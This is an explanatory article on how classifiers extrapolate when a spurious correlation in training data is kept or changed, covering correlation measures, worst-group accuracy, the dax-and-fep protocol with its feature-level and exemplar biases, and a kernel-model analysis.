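# How models extrapolate when a spurious correlation in their training data is preserved or changed

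## What a spurious correlation is and how its strength is measured

Machine-learning classifiers learn to assign labels from labelled examples, using whatever regularities in those examples help. Some of these regularities have little to do with what the label means. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can do well on cow pictures by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes networks that fail on a cow at the beach for this reason, and a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. The detector had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there.

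The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. Grass is the cue, a feature that may occur with the label without determining it. The animal itself is the defining feature, which determines the correct label. Cues are also called distractors, shortcuts or spurious features, and defining features are also called discriminant, core or invariant features.

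Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for a correlation that is not causal and comes from chance or from a third variable behind both. Bell and Wang (2026) reviewed 287 machine-learning papers in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found a causal definition in only 12. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious was that it fails to carry over to new data (126 papers). Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (104), harmful (80) or not something a person would use (53), and some papers gave more than one reason. A correlation can meet one definition but not another. For example, tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious to a statistician, but it is steady enough to predict one from the other.

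The carry-over meaning suits experiments that deliberately keep or change a correlation. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, also uses it. Its weakness, as Bell and Wang point out, is that papers rarely specify which new data the correlation must carry over to, and no correlation holds in all conceivable data. Artificial tasks avoid much of this problem because the experimenter writes the labelling rule and chooses the new data.

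### Two features, four combinations

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, use a task simple enough for readers to try on themselves. Every object has a colour, green or purple, and a shape, diamond or circle. Green objects are "daxes" and purple ones are "feps", invented names that mean nothing to a person or a network beforehand. Colour is the defining feature and shape is the cue. (The paper's formal diagram swaps the two roles, which changes nothing in the argument.)

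Half of the training examples are feps (class 0) and half are daxes (class 1). The makeup of the training set then depends only on p0, the share of feps that are circles, and p1, the share of daxes that are circles. The table gives each combination of class and shape as a share of the training set.

| | Diamond (cue absent) | Circle (cue present) |
|---|---|---|
| Purple: "fep", class 0 | (1 − p0)/2 | p0/2 |
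| Green: "dax", class 1 | (1 − p1)/2 | p1/2 |

Suppose that p0 is 0.5 and p1 is 0. Then a quarter of the examples are purple diamonds, a quarter are purple circles, half are green diamonds, and none are green circles. The support of the training data is the set of combinations that occur in it, however rarely. The green circle is the held-out combination.

A learner that labels by colour gets all of these training examples right, and so does one that says "dax" only to objects that are both green and diamond-shaped. The two rules disagree only on the green circle. Each empty cell doubles the number of labellings of the table that fit the data. If the training set holds only purple circles and green diamonds, two cells are empty and four labellings fit: one by colour, one by shape, and two that use both. The number of empty cells grows quickly as the features take more values. *An Analysis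 of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of a training set with red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, which fills three cells out of nine.

The data do not determine which of these rules a model learns. That depends on its inductive bias, the tendency to learn some rules over others that comes from the model's design and training procedure.

### From shares to a correlation

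Dasgupta and colleagues compute the strength of the correlation from p0 and p1:

ρ = a / √(b(1 − b)), where a = (p0 − p1)/2 and b = (p0 + p1)/2

b is the share of circles in the whole training set, and a is half the difference between the two classes' shares of circles. Apart from its sign, ρ is the linear correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. For p0 = 0.5 and p1 = 0, both a and b equal 0.25, so the denominator is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433, and ρ is about 0.58. If every fep is a circle and every dax is a diamond, ρ is 1.

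ρ is positive when the cue is associated with class 0, the feps, and negative when it is associated with class 1. Coding class and cue as 0 and 1 and computing the usual correlation coefficient gives a number of the same size with the opposite sign.

If the cue never varies, ρ is undefined. For example, a training set made only of diamonds has p0 = p1 = 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. Since ρ shrinks towards zero as circles become rare, we could define it as zero here. But ρ is also zero when p0 = p1 = 0.5, where all four combinations occur equally often, so the same value would describe both that training set and one missing two of the combinations.

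Even when ρ is defined, different training sets can have the same value. With p0 = 0.825 and p1 = 0.25, ρ is again 0.58, but now one training example in eight is a green circle, the combination that was missing before. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that a single correlation figure does not determine the makeup of the training data, so they set p0 and p1 separately.

Other papers use a different single number. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses the majority fraction, which is the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label according to the training correlation. These are the aligned examples, and the rest are conflicting examples. When circles go with feps, purple circles and green diamonds are aligned, and the majority fraction is 1/2 + a. In that paper, the two aligned groups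 are the same size as each other, and so are the two conflicting groups. The size of ρ is then twice the majority fraction minus one, so the paper's usual majority fraction of 0.9 corresponds to a ρ of size 0.8. Without this balance, the same ρ can correspond to different majority fractions: the two training sets with a ρ of 0.58 have majority fractions of 0.75 and 0.79. The percentage in a benchmark name such as "Waterbirds-95%" is a share of aligned examples, so readers have to convert it before comparing it with a ρ.

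All of these numbers describe the data, not whether a trained model relies on the cue. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, defines the two separately. It counts an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label if knowing the attribute changes the label's probability at all, and then determines which of those attributes the classifier uses. The first definition is very loose, since on its own it would include the feature that defines the label, but it is sound to identify correlations in the data before testing whether the model uses them.

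### Why an ordinary test set does not show reliance on the cue

Researchers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. Apart from chance variation, this test set has the same p0 and p1 as the training set, so a combination missing from one is also missing from the other. With no green circles in either set, the colour rule and the rule that requires a green diamond both score 100%, however much test data of the same kind is added.

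Geirhos and colleagues show this with pictures of stars and moons. In their training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Moons are also smaller, so a network could sort the pictures by shape, number of white pixels or location, and testing it on pictures with the same layout would not reveal which it used. Their small fully connected network had learned location. It did very well on the matching test set but no better than chance once location no longer predicted the shape. They note that a convolutional network's architecture would have prevented it from taking this shortcut.

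Which rule a model learns can even depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different predictors with equally good scores on ordinary held-out data. When they varied only arbitrary settings such as the random seed, they got models that scored similarly on those data but behaved differently under other conditions.

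D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a worse situation, in which the cue carries information that the defining feature lacks. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors make around lesions they think are cancerous. The doctors may have known things the image does not show, so a classifier that uses the ink can do better on the ordinary test. In the dax and fep task, colour predicts every label, so the ordinary test cannot distinguish a model that uses colour from one that uses the defining feature.

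An ordinary test, which preserves the spurious correlation from training, can hide how much a model relies on it. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained six image networks to tell men from women in celebrity photographs from CelebA, with hair colour as the spurious cue. The networks averaged 99.1% on test faces with the same link between hair colour and gender. When the link changed but the mix of hair colours stayed the same, they averaged 28.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have relied heavily on hair colour. The ordinary test also ranked the networks misleadingly, as VGG11 had the lowest score on it but the second highest on the changed data.

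### Worst-group accuracy

Test sets often contain few examples in which the cue conflicts with the label, so average accuracy can hide a model's errors on them. If the cue matches the label in 95% of test examples, a classifier that uses only the cue is 95% accurate. Researchers usually address this by computing accuracy separately for each combination of label and cue and reporting the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy.

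Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land. Waterbirds mostly appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. A network with standard training reached a test accuracy of 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. For hair colour in CelebA, where gender is the spurious cue, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The same networks got at least 99.9% of the worst group right in training, so checking each group's training accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

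Those figures are old. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy above 90% on Waterbirds, even in a version whose training data contain no conflicting examples. Its method pre-trains the model to disregard backgrounds, so someone must first identify the background as the cue. Results from standard training still vary widely. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) found that it gave worst-group accuracies between 0.20 and 0.84 on Waterbirds and CelebA. The study had already discarded 33 of its 200 runs, across all training methods, because their worst-group accuracy was too low, so the full range may extend lower. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) uses the same measure on models that link images and text, and concludes that larger models alone do not solve the problem. One of its benchmarks has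 two cues, the background and a second object, and therefore eight groups instead of four.

Worst-group accuracy can be measured only on a test set that contains every group and has the cue labelled. A test set split at random from data without green circles has no green-circle group to score. Worst-group accuracy is also a poor guide to which rule a model follows. A classifier that goes by shape alone gets all green circles and all purple diamonds wrong, while one that labels only green diamonds "dax" gets just the green circles wrong, yet both have a worst-group accuracy of zero. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained more than 10,000 models and found that improving worst-group accuracy can worsen other important measures.

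### Changing the training data and changing the test data

An experimenter can alter the correlation in the training data or the test data. Changing p0 and p1 in the training data means training a new model, which may learn a different rule. Changing them in the test data leaves the model as it was. Its accuracy on any mixture is the average of its accuracies on the four combinations, weighted by how common each one is, so a new mixture changes only the weights, as long as the objects within each combination stay the same. The accuracy of a classifier that uses only shape equals the share of aligned examples in the test set.

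*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) varied the training data and kept a fixed test set in which all combinations are equally common, so differences in score came from what the models had learned. Other researchers take one trained model and keep, weaken, remove, reverse or replace the correlation in its test data. Test data also matters because a model can learn the defining features and still use the cue. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), which includes a case study of skin cancer images, found that models learned those features under both strong and weak correlations, but still used the cue when the test images contained it. A statement that "the correlation was 0.58" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which data had that correlation.

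### Interpolation and extrapolation

An interpolation test uses inputs within the range and combinations covered in training. An extrapolation test uses inputs outside that range or a combination held out of training. If the training examples of daxes and feps include no green circles, a new purple circle tests interpolation and a green circle tests extrapolation.

The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is useful only at the level of features like shape and colour. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a geometrical definition, in which a new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The paper shows that this almost never happens with more than about 100 dimensions. Even when images were described by 30 numbers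 from inside a trained network, at most 14% of the test images in three standard datasets fell inside the hull. Practically every image test is therefore an extrapolation test when measured in pixels, so the term no longer separates one test from another. The definition still works for the two-by-two table, because if the four combinations are the corners of a square, the green circle lies outside the triangle formed by the other three.

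Two further uses of "interpolation" cause confusion. Balestriero and colleagues warn about the term "interpolation regime", which means that a model has reached zero error on its training data and implies nothing about where the test points lie. Dasgupta and colleagues use "interpolation" for building an intermediate training mixture, a training set whose proportions lie between those of two others. Starting from p0 = 0.5 and p1 = 0, they lower p0 to 0.32 in one mixture and raise p1 to 0.1 in another. Both changes reduce ρ from 0.58 to 0.44, and in both cases they still test with the combination that was originally missing. This remains an extrapolation test after the first change but, strictly speaking, not after the second, because one training example in twenty is now a green circle.

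## Testing a model on a feature combination it has never seen

A model trained without green circles might call one a "fep" because shape is easier for it to learn than colour, because it classifies objects by their overall similarity to the training examples, or because it never learned colour properly. Dasgupta and colleagues separate these explanations by training the same kind of model on three datasets and giving each resulting model the same test.

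The design comes from cognitive psychology, which distinguishes two ways of categorizing objects. A rule-based learner uses the fewest features that separate the categories. A similarity-based learner compares all the features of a new object with those of examples it has already seen, called exemplars. Psychologists have found evidence of both in people. A learner can also fall between the two, using more features than it needs but not all of them.

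### Three training conditions

The three training sets are the same size, and none contains a green circle. They differ only in p0 and p1, the shares of feps and daxes, respectively, that are circles. The last two columns of the table show how learners with no prior preference for colour or shape classify the green circle, which is a dax.

| Condition | p0, p1 | Training examples | Rule-based learner | Similarity-based learner |
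|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 1, 0 | 1/2 purple circles, 1/2 green diamonds | either, equally often | either, equally often |
| Zero shot | 0, 0 | 1/2 purple diamonds, 1/2 green diamonds | "dax" | "dax" |
| Partial exposure | 0.5, 0 | 1/4 purple diamonds, 1/4 purple circles, 1/2 green diamonds | "dax" | either, equally often |

In cue conflict, colour and shape predict the label equally well. A rule-based learner needs only one of them, and nothing in the data favours either. For a similarity-based learner, the green circle is a tie, because it matches the daxes in colour and the feps in shape. Dasgupta and colleagues still expect most people to answer "fep", because earlier research found that people extend names to new objects based on shape.

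In the zero-shot condition, all the training examples are diamonds, so the circle is a new shape. Colour is the only feature that varies in training, so a rule-based learner uses it and labels the green circle "dax". A similarity-based learner gives the same answer, because the circle shares its colour with the daxes and nothing with the feps. This condition therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of learner, but it serves as a baseline for whether a model has learned colour and can still use it when the shape is unfamiliar.

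Partial exposure adds purple circles to the training data. Colour still separates all the daxes from the feps, but shape alone does not, because both groups now include diamonds. The rule-based learner therefore uses colour and classifies the green circle as a "dax". The purple diamonds don't affect the similarity-based learner's answer, because they share neither colour nor shape with the green circle. The purple circles share its shape and the green diamonds share its colour, which produces the same tie as in cue conflict. The two learners respond differently only in this condition.

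The tie depends on counting each kind of object once. Green diamonds are twice as common as purple circles in partial exposure, so a learner that added up its similarity to every example would still favor "dax". A similarity-based model could therefore stay above 50%.

A fourth condition, full exposure (p0 = p1 = 0.5), contains all four combinations in equal numbers. It does not test extrapolation, but it is a useful end point for intermediate training mixtures.

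### Feature-level bias and exemplar bias

Two measures follow from the three conditions. Both use accuracy on the held-out combination, averaged over repeated training runs:

feature-level bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy in partial exposure

Feature-level bias ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. It is positive if the model relies more on the defining feature and negative if it relies more on the cue. Exemplar bias is zero for a purely rule-based learner, which performs equally well with and without the purple circles. It is larger the more the purple circles reduce the model's performance.

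The two measures are not independent. A purely similarity-based learner scores the same in partial exposure as in cue conflict. If it also finds the cue easier to learn, both scores fall and its exemplar bias rises, so a large exemplar bias can partly reflect an easy cue. If a model scores any higher in partial exposure than in cue conflict, however, it has made some use of the rule.

A feature-level bias of zero is also ambiguous. The model may weigh both features equally, it may have learned neither, or half of the training runs may have settled on colour and half on shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a well-known image benchmark that is also called cue conflict. The benchmark shows already-trained networks pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and reports what share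 of the correct answers match the shape rather than the texture. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Dasgupta and colleagues reduce this problem in their text and image experiments by discarding models that do poorly on the combinations used in training.

Kim and colleagues also found that many of the benchmark's pictures hardly show one of their two features. When 88 people identified the shapes and textures, their agreement on texture was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shape. A measured preference may therefore reflect the pictures more than the network. In the dax and fep protocol, feature-level bias is meant to include how easy a feature is to learn. The bias still depends on both the model and the particular pair of features, so a bias towards colour in one dataset need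 not reappear in another.

### Points in a plane

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the measures on models whose behaviour they could predict. Each object was a point in a plane. Its horizontal position determined the class and its vertical position was the cue. The four combinations formed round clouds of points centred at (±3, ±3), and they held out the upper-right cloud. The two directions are interchangeable, so feature-level bias was zero by design and any exemplar bias had to have another source.

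The rule-based model was a linear logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line. In cue conflict, the two training clouds lie at opposite corners, and the line between them runs diagonally through the held-out cloud, so accuracy is at chance. In partial exposure, a third training cloud turns the line vertical, so the held-out points fall on the correct side. This model had no exemplar bias.

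The researchers then gave the regression one more input, the product of the two coordinates, which lets it draw curved boundaries. This made its exemplar bias substantial. Penalising large weights reduced the bias, and a different penalty, L1, which tends to set unneeded weights to exactly zero, removed it. The measure thus rose and fell with the number of features the model used, as it should.

The similarity-based learners were Gaussian processes, which predict the label of a new point from the labels of training points, giving more influence to nearby ones. The lengthscale setting determines how quickly that influence fades with distance. The centre of the held-out cloud is six units from the nearest cloud of each class and about 8.5 units from the remaining cloud. With a short lengthscale, only the two nearest clouds affect the prediction, and they have different labels. Exemplar bias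 was generally high for Gaussian processes and increased as the lengthscale got shorter.

Small neural networks had more exemplar bias than the linear model and less than the Gaussian process. Widening a single hidden layer from two units to 16 increased the bias. Arranging 16 units in four layers of four gave about the same bias as the wide network, although deep networks can represent more complicated functions than wide ones of the same size. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that a network needs some flexibility to show exemplar bias, but that flexibility alone does not determine how much it shows. The evidence on width is shaky, however, because they write in an appendix that the 16-unit network had the lowest exemplar bias of all.

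Partial exposure also has a spurious correlation (ρ = 0.58) that zero shot lacks, but this correlation does not seem to explain the whole drop in accuracy. Models trained on other mixtures with the same ρ, but with some examples of the missing combination, were much more accurate on that combination, close to the zero-shot level.

### Film reviews

The second experiment used IMDb film reviews, with the reviewer's opinion, positive or negative, as the defining feature. For the cue, Dasgupta and colleagues chose the word "film" because it appears in about half of the reviews and is equally common in positive and negative ones. By selecting which reviews went into the training set, they could create any association between the word and the opinion. The test reviews contained "film" and expressed the opinion that the word never appeared with in training.

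The model was an LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word and keeps a running memory of it. It had one layer of 20 units. The researchers trained it from 20 random starting points in each condition and left out runs with less than 80% accuracy on validation data.

| Training condition | Accuracy on the held-out combination |
|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 19.7% |
| Zero shot | 84% |
| Partial exposure | 30.1% |

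The feature-level bias is −0.30, so the network relied much more on the word than on the opinion when either was enough to classify the review. This is unsurprising, since spotting one word is much easier than recognizing the tone of a whole review. The zero-shot result shows that the network could learn to recognize the tone, and that an unfamiliar word did not affect it much.

In partial exposure, the network saw reviews both with and without "film" for one of the two opinions, so the word alone could no longer classify all the training data. Accuracy still fell by 54 percentage points, an exemplar bias of 0.54. A purely rule-based network would have stayed at 84%, and a purely similarity-based one would have dropped to the cue-conflict level of 19.7%. The actual accuracy was about a sixth of the way from 19.7% to 84%, so the network made some use of the opinion but mostly followed the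 word. Because the word was much easier to learn than the opinion, we cannot tell from this experiment how large the exemplar bias would be for two equally easy features.

### Faces

The third experiment addresses that question with CelebA photographs, which are labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes. Any attribute can serve as the defining feature and any other as the cue. Dasgupta and colleagues chose six pairs that divide the photographs fairly evenly, so that each combination had enough examples. In four pairs, the networks had to tell men from women, and the cue was blond hair, arched eyebrows, high cheekbones or an open mouth. In the fifth, they had to recognise an open mouth, with the person's sex as the cue, and in the sixth, lipstick, with an open mouth as the cue.

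The researchers trained ResNets, a standard type of image network, at three depths (10, 18 and 34 layers) and six widths. They trained each of these 18 sizes 30 times and discarded runs whose validation accuracy was below 75% on the combinations seen in training.

Feature-level bias varied widely between pairs of features. "Male" was much easier for the networks to learn than "high cheekbones", while "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick" were about equally hard. Exemplar bias also varied, but for every pair the networks did worse in partial exposure than in zero shot, or at least not significantly better.

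To separate the two biases, the researchers converted accuracies to log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, then plotted one bias against the other and fitted a straight line. Where feature-level bias is zero, the line still gives a positive exemplar bias, so partial exposure hurt the networks even when the cue was no easier to learn than the defining feature. This is the paper's best evidence that exemplar bias is separate from feature-level bias, although the line is fitted to only six pairs, four of which have the same defining feature.

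Network size had no systematic effect on exemplar bias. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that facial attributes are complicated enough that any network able to learn them is already flexible enough to show the bias. Their plane experiment fits this explanation, since the bias was greater in the 16-unit network than in the two-unit one but did not increase further in the deeper network.

### Why more varied training data made extrapolation worse

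Partial exposure includes everything in zero shot plus a new feature combination, yet the models extrapolated worse from it. A model that sorts diamonds by colour already classifies the added purple circles correctly, so it could keep its decision boundary without making any extra training errors.

The added examples give the model something else to learn. In the zero-shot condition it never sees a circle, so it can form no association with one, but in partial exposure every circle it sees is a fep. Diamonds are less informative, since two thirds of them are daxes and one third are feps. A rule-based learner ignores shape because colour is sufficient. A learner that uses every available feature willIt count the green circle's shape as evidence for "fep" and its colour as evidence for "dax". Mathematical analysis can show how the label it chooses depends on the strength of the cue and on which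 combinations are available.

Real datasets can unintentionally resemble partial exposure. According to *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), only 1,387 of CelebA's training photographs, or 0.85%, show blond men. Dasgupta and colleagues tested how removing a whole group of correctly labelled training photographs affected a small ResNet's accuracy on blond men. When the task was to tell men from women, removing blond women raised accuracy from 60.2% to 75.1%. When the task was to recognise blond hair, removing men with other hair colours raised it from 49.8% to 68.2%.

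This remedy does not always work. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50, a larger, pretrained network, to recognise blond hair in CelebA. They removed each of the four groups in turn from the training and validation data, but always kept all four in the test set.

| Group removed | Worst-group accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|
| None | 52.0% |
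| Men without blond hair | 86.7% |
| Women without blond hair | 37.7% |
| Blond men | 27.7% |
| Blond women | 4.0% |

Removing men without blond hair from the training data helped a great deal, even though the network then had to classify such men without having seen any. One likely reason is that the only men left in training were the few blond ones, too few for the network to learn a strong link between being a man and being blond. Removing any other group made the results worse. The groups in this dataset differ greatly in size, so these figures also reflect how rare blond hair is. The original protocol avoids this problem by using balanced classes.

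Mahajan and colleagues also show that three combinations can be enough to work out the fourth. They assume that each feature contributes a separate term to the logarithm of an image's probability, and that these terms add up. In the dax and fep task, the score for a green circle is then the score for a green diamond, plus that for a purple circle, minus that for a purple diamond, up to a constant. Cue conflict provides only two of these three terms. Their method trains a classifier to predict both features in this additive form, then adjusts it for a test in which all combinations are equally common. With blond men missing from the training data, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 27.7% for standard training. The poor result therefore came largely from how the network was trained, rather than from a lack of information in the data. The method requires labels for the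 cue as well as the class.

Adding data can also do harm when no combination is missing. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays, first with data from one hospital and then with data from a second hospital added. They tested both versions on patients from both hospitals. The second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of the cases, and in 51% when the total number of training images stayed the same. Disease rates differ between hospitals, so a network trained on the combined data can use the hospital as a cue for disease. In 37 of the 47 cases that got worse, accuracy rose for the patients whom this cue would classify correctly and fell for the rest, as expected if the networks used it.

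Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained image networks to identify both an object and its viewing angle. Accuracy on held-out combinations improved substantially as the training set included more object-and-angle combinations, although the total number of images stayed the same. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) also found that, for pairs of features such as shape and colour, training on more feature values and more combinations helped, but adding images of the same combinations did not.

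These findings are compatible with those of Dasgupta and colleagues. With two colours and two shapes, and green circles held out, every circle in training must be purple, so any exposure to circles ties them to one label. With ten colours, circles could appear in several colours other than green, which would weaken the tie between circles and any one colour. Madan and colleagues used every object and every angle equally often, and Uselis and colleagues also spread their combinations evenly. Both teams trained their networks to predict both features, which favours learning them separately. More variety did harm in the dax and fep protocol because the new cue value appeared with only one label.

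### Limits of the protocol

Using two binary features makes the logic easy to follow, but it also forces this one-sided exposure. Dasgupta and colleagues outline an extension to more features, in which the label changes only when several defining features are all present, but their experiments use only pairs of features.

The protocol also requires labels for both features. Researchers can easily search for a word like "film", and CelebA comes with attribute labels, but they cannot test a cue that nobody has identified. They also need enough examples of every combination, which is why the six CelebA pairs divide the photographs fairly evenly. This requirement makes rare cues, which may matter most in practice, the hardest to study this way.

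The models were small even for 2022. Varying the networks from 10 to 34 layers made no difference, but this is weak evidence about systems thousands of times larger. Researchers have since run the same kind of test on transformers, the networks behind current language models. The paper does not establish which properties of a model produce exemplar bias, but it suggests studying the choice of optimiser and other training settings.

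A model can have a low exemplar bias and still extrapolate poorly. For example, a model that scores 55% in both the zero-shot and partial-exposure conditions has no exemplar bias, but it has barely learned to apply the defining feature to the new cue value. The three accuracies are therefore more informative than the two differences computed from them.

### When similarity is the better guide

In the dax and fep task, colour determines the label everywhere, so using shape can only do harm. Many practical tasks are like this. In their conference slides, Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a truck in front of a bright sky, where the truck is an obstacle whatever the sky looks like.

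In other tasks, the general rule has real exceptions. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but "sing" becomes "sang" and "ring" becomes "rang". A learner that applied the general rule to "spring" would produce "springed", while one that used its similarity to "sing" and "ring" would correctly produce "sprang". Circles might likewise follow a different rule from diamonds. Dasgupta and colleagues expect such exceptions in long-tailed data, where a few kinds of example are common and many are rare, and they consider similarity-based learning preferable there.

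If a training set has no green circles, they could follow the colour rule or be an exception to it. Whether a model should extend the rule to them depends on what else is known about the subject. A high exemplar bias is therefore a fault only where the same rule holds for every combination.

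## Why the available combinations and the strength of the cue decide the answer

For kernel models, we can calculate exactly whether the green circle's colour or its shape determines the model's answer in partial exposure. The result depends on which combinations occur in training and on how much each feature contributes to the similarity between objects. Most neural networks are not kernel models, but some come close, and the calculation accounts for much of what Dasgupta and colleagues measured.

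### Kernel models and minimum-norm fitting

A kernel model scores a new input by comparing it with the training examples. A fixed function K, the kernel, gives the similarity of any two inputs. Training attaches a number a to each example, and the score of a new input x is

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

When the labels are −1 and +1, the sign of the score gives the predicted class, and its size indicates how far the input lies from the boundary between the classes. The Gaussian processes in the plane experiment are models of this type.

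We can also write a kernel model as a weighted sum of fixed features of the input. Usually many sets of weights fit the training data. If gradient descent, the standard training method, starts with all weights at zero, it ends at the minimum-norm solution, which is the set of weights that fits the data with the smallest sum of squares. This solution spreads weight over every feature that can help. Suppose two features are present in an example and their weights must add up to 1. The sum of squares is 1 for weights of 1 and 0, but only 0.5 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5. A minimum-norm model therefore uses both features, unlike a rule-based learner.

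A neural network behaves like a kernel model when its internal representation of the inputs hardly changes during training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes this "lazy" regime, in which the parameters barely move from their starting values. Under the corresponding kernel, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), two inputs are similar if a training step on one also changes the network's output on the other. In the opposite regime, called "rich" or feature-learning, the representation adapts to the task. Practical networks are often far from the lazy regime.

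### Adding up familiar parts

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, study kernel models whose inputs consist of separate components, such as a colour and a shape. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so red is no more similar to orange than to blue. An appendix extends the main theorem to kernels in which a shared shape increases similarity more than a shared colour does.

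They prove that the score of any input is a sum of values, one for each component and each combination of components that the input has in common with some training example. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. In the dax and fep task, the score of a training example is

value of its colour + value of its shape + value of that particular pair

The pair value lets the model fit any labels. No training example is both green and a circle, so the held-out green circle has no pair value. Its score is the value of green plus the value of circle.

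The proof groups the training examples by the parts they share with the new input. Each shared part contributes the sum of the learned numbers of the examples that contain it, multiplied by the similarity that the part adds. If no training example contains the pair, the pair contributes nothing.

This limits what a kernel model can extrapolate. Suppose that green diamonds and purple circles were daxes, and purple diamonds and green circles were feps. A kernel model trained on the first three combinations would label the green circle "dax", because green and circles appeared only in daxes during training. No kernel that meets the theorem's assumptions would reliably recover the rule. A model can label by colour, however, by giving green a positive value, purple a negative one and both shapes zero. It can therefore represent the right rule in all of Dasgupta and colleagues' conditions, and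 the remaining question is whether minimum-norm fitting finds it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Daxes are green and labelled +1, and feps are purple and labelled −1. Every object has a similarity of 1 to itself, u to an object that shares only its colour, v to one that shares only its shape, and 0 to one that shares neither. The remainder, 1 − u − v, is the weight of the pair.

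In partial exposure, the numbers attached to the purple diamond (a₁), the purple circle (a₂) and the green diamond (a₃) must reproduce the three labels:

a₁ + u·a₂ + v·a₃ = −1

u·a₁ + a₂ = −1

v·a₁ + a₃ = +1

The green circle shares its shape with the purple circle and its colour with the green diamond, so its score is v·a₂ + u·a₃. The other two conditions have two equations each, and solving them gives the scores below. The correct answer is +1.

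| Condition | Score of the green circle | u = 0.25, v = 0.25 | u = 0.1, v = 0.6 | u = 0.4, v = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | u − v | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Zero shot | u/(1 − v) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Partial exposure | (u − v) + 2uv(1 − u + v)/(1 − u² − v²) | 0.14 | −0.21 | 1 |

When u and v are equal, the last two formulas reduce to those that Lippl and Stachenfeld derive for the same conditions.

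In the zero-shot column where both are 0.25, the green diamond's score of 1 consists of 0.33 for being green and 0.67 for the specific combination of green and diamond. The green circle gets only the 0.33, because the model has stored the rest of the answer in a combination that the circle does not have. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this loss a memorization leak.

Partial exposure adds a second problem, shortcut bias, which is a partial reliance on a cue that predicts most of the training labels. Here that cue is shape. Shape alone can account for two of the three training combinations, which leaves only the purple diamond for the pair value to correct, and using shape lowers the sum of squares. Green now has a value of 0.32, but circle has −0.18 because every circle in training was a fep, so the sum is 0.14.

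A score of 0.14 is still positive, so a model without noise would label the green circle correctly. But real inputs vary, and Cheng and Lippl (2026) point out in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* that random variation more easily pushes an input across the boundary when its score is close to zero. A lower score in partial exposure would therefore usually mean lower accuracy.

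In the next column the cue is much stronger than the defining feature. The scores are in the same order as the accuracies on IMDb film reviews and fall on the same side of chance. The example shows that a strong cue is enough to produce this pattern, but it does not predict the result, because the values of u and v do not come from the film-review network.

The cue is equally strong in the last column, but partial exposure does no harm. There, u and v add up to 1, so the pair has no weight and the model cannot memorise combinations. The three training scores determine the fourth, as in Mahajan and colleagues' additive model: 1 + (−1) − (−1) = 1. A strong cue therefore causes exemplar bias only in a model that can also memorise combinations. This fits the plane experiment, where logistic regression showed exemplar bias once it was given the product of the two coordinates, which acts as a pair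 feature.

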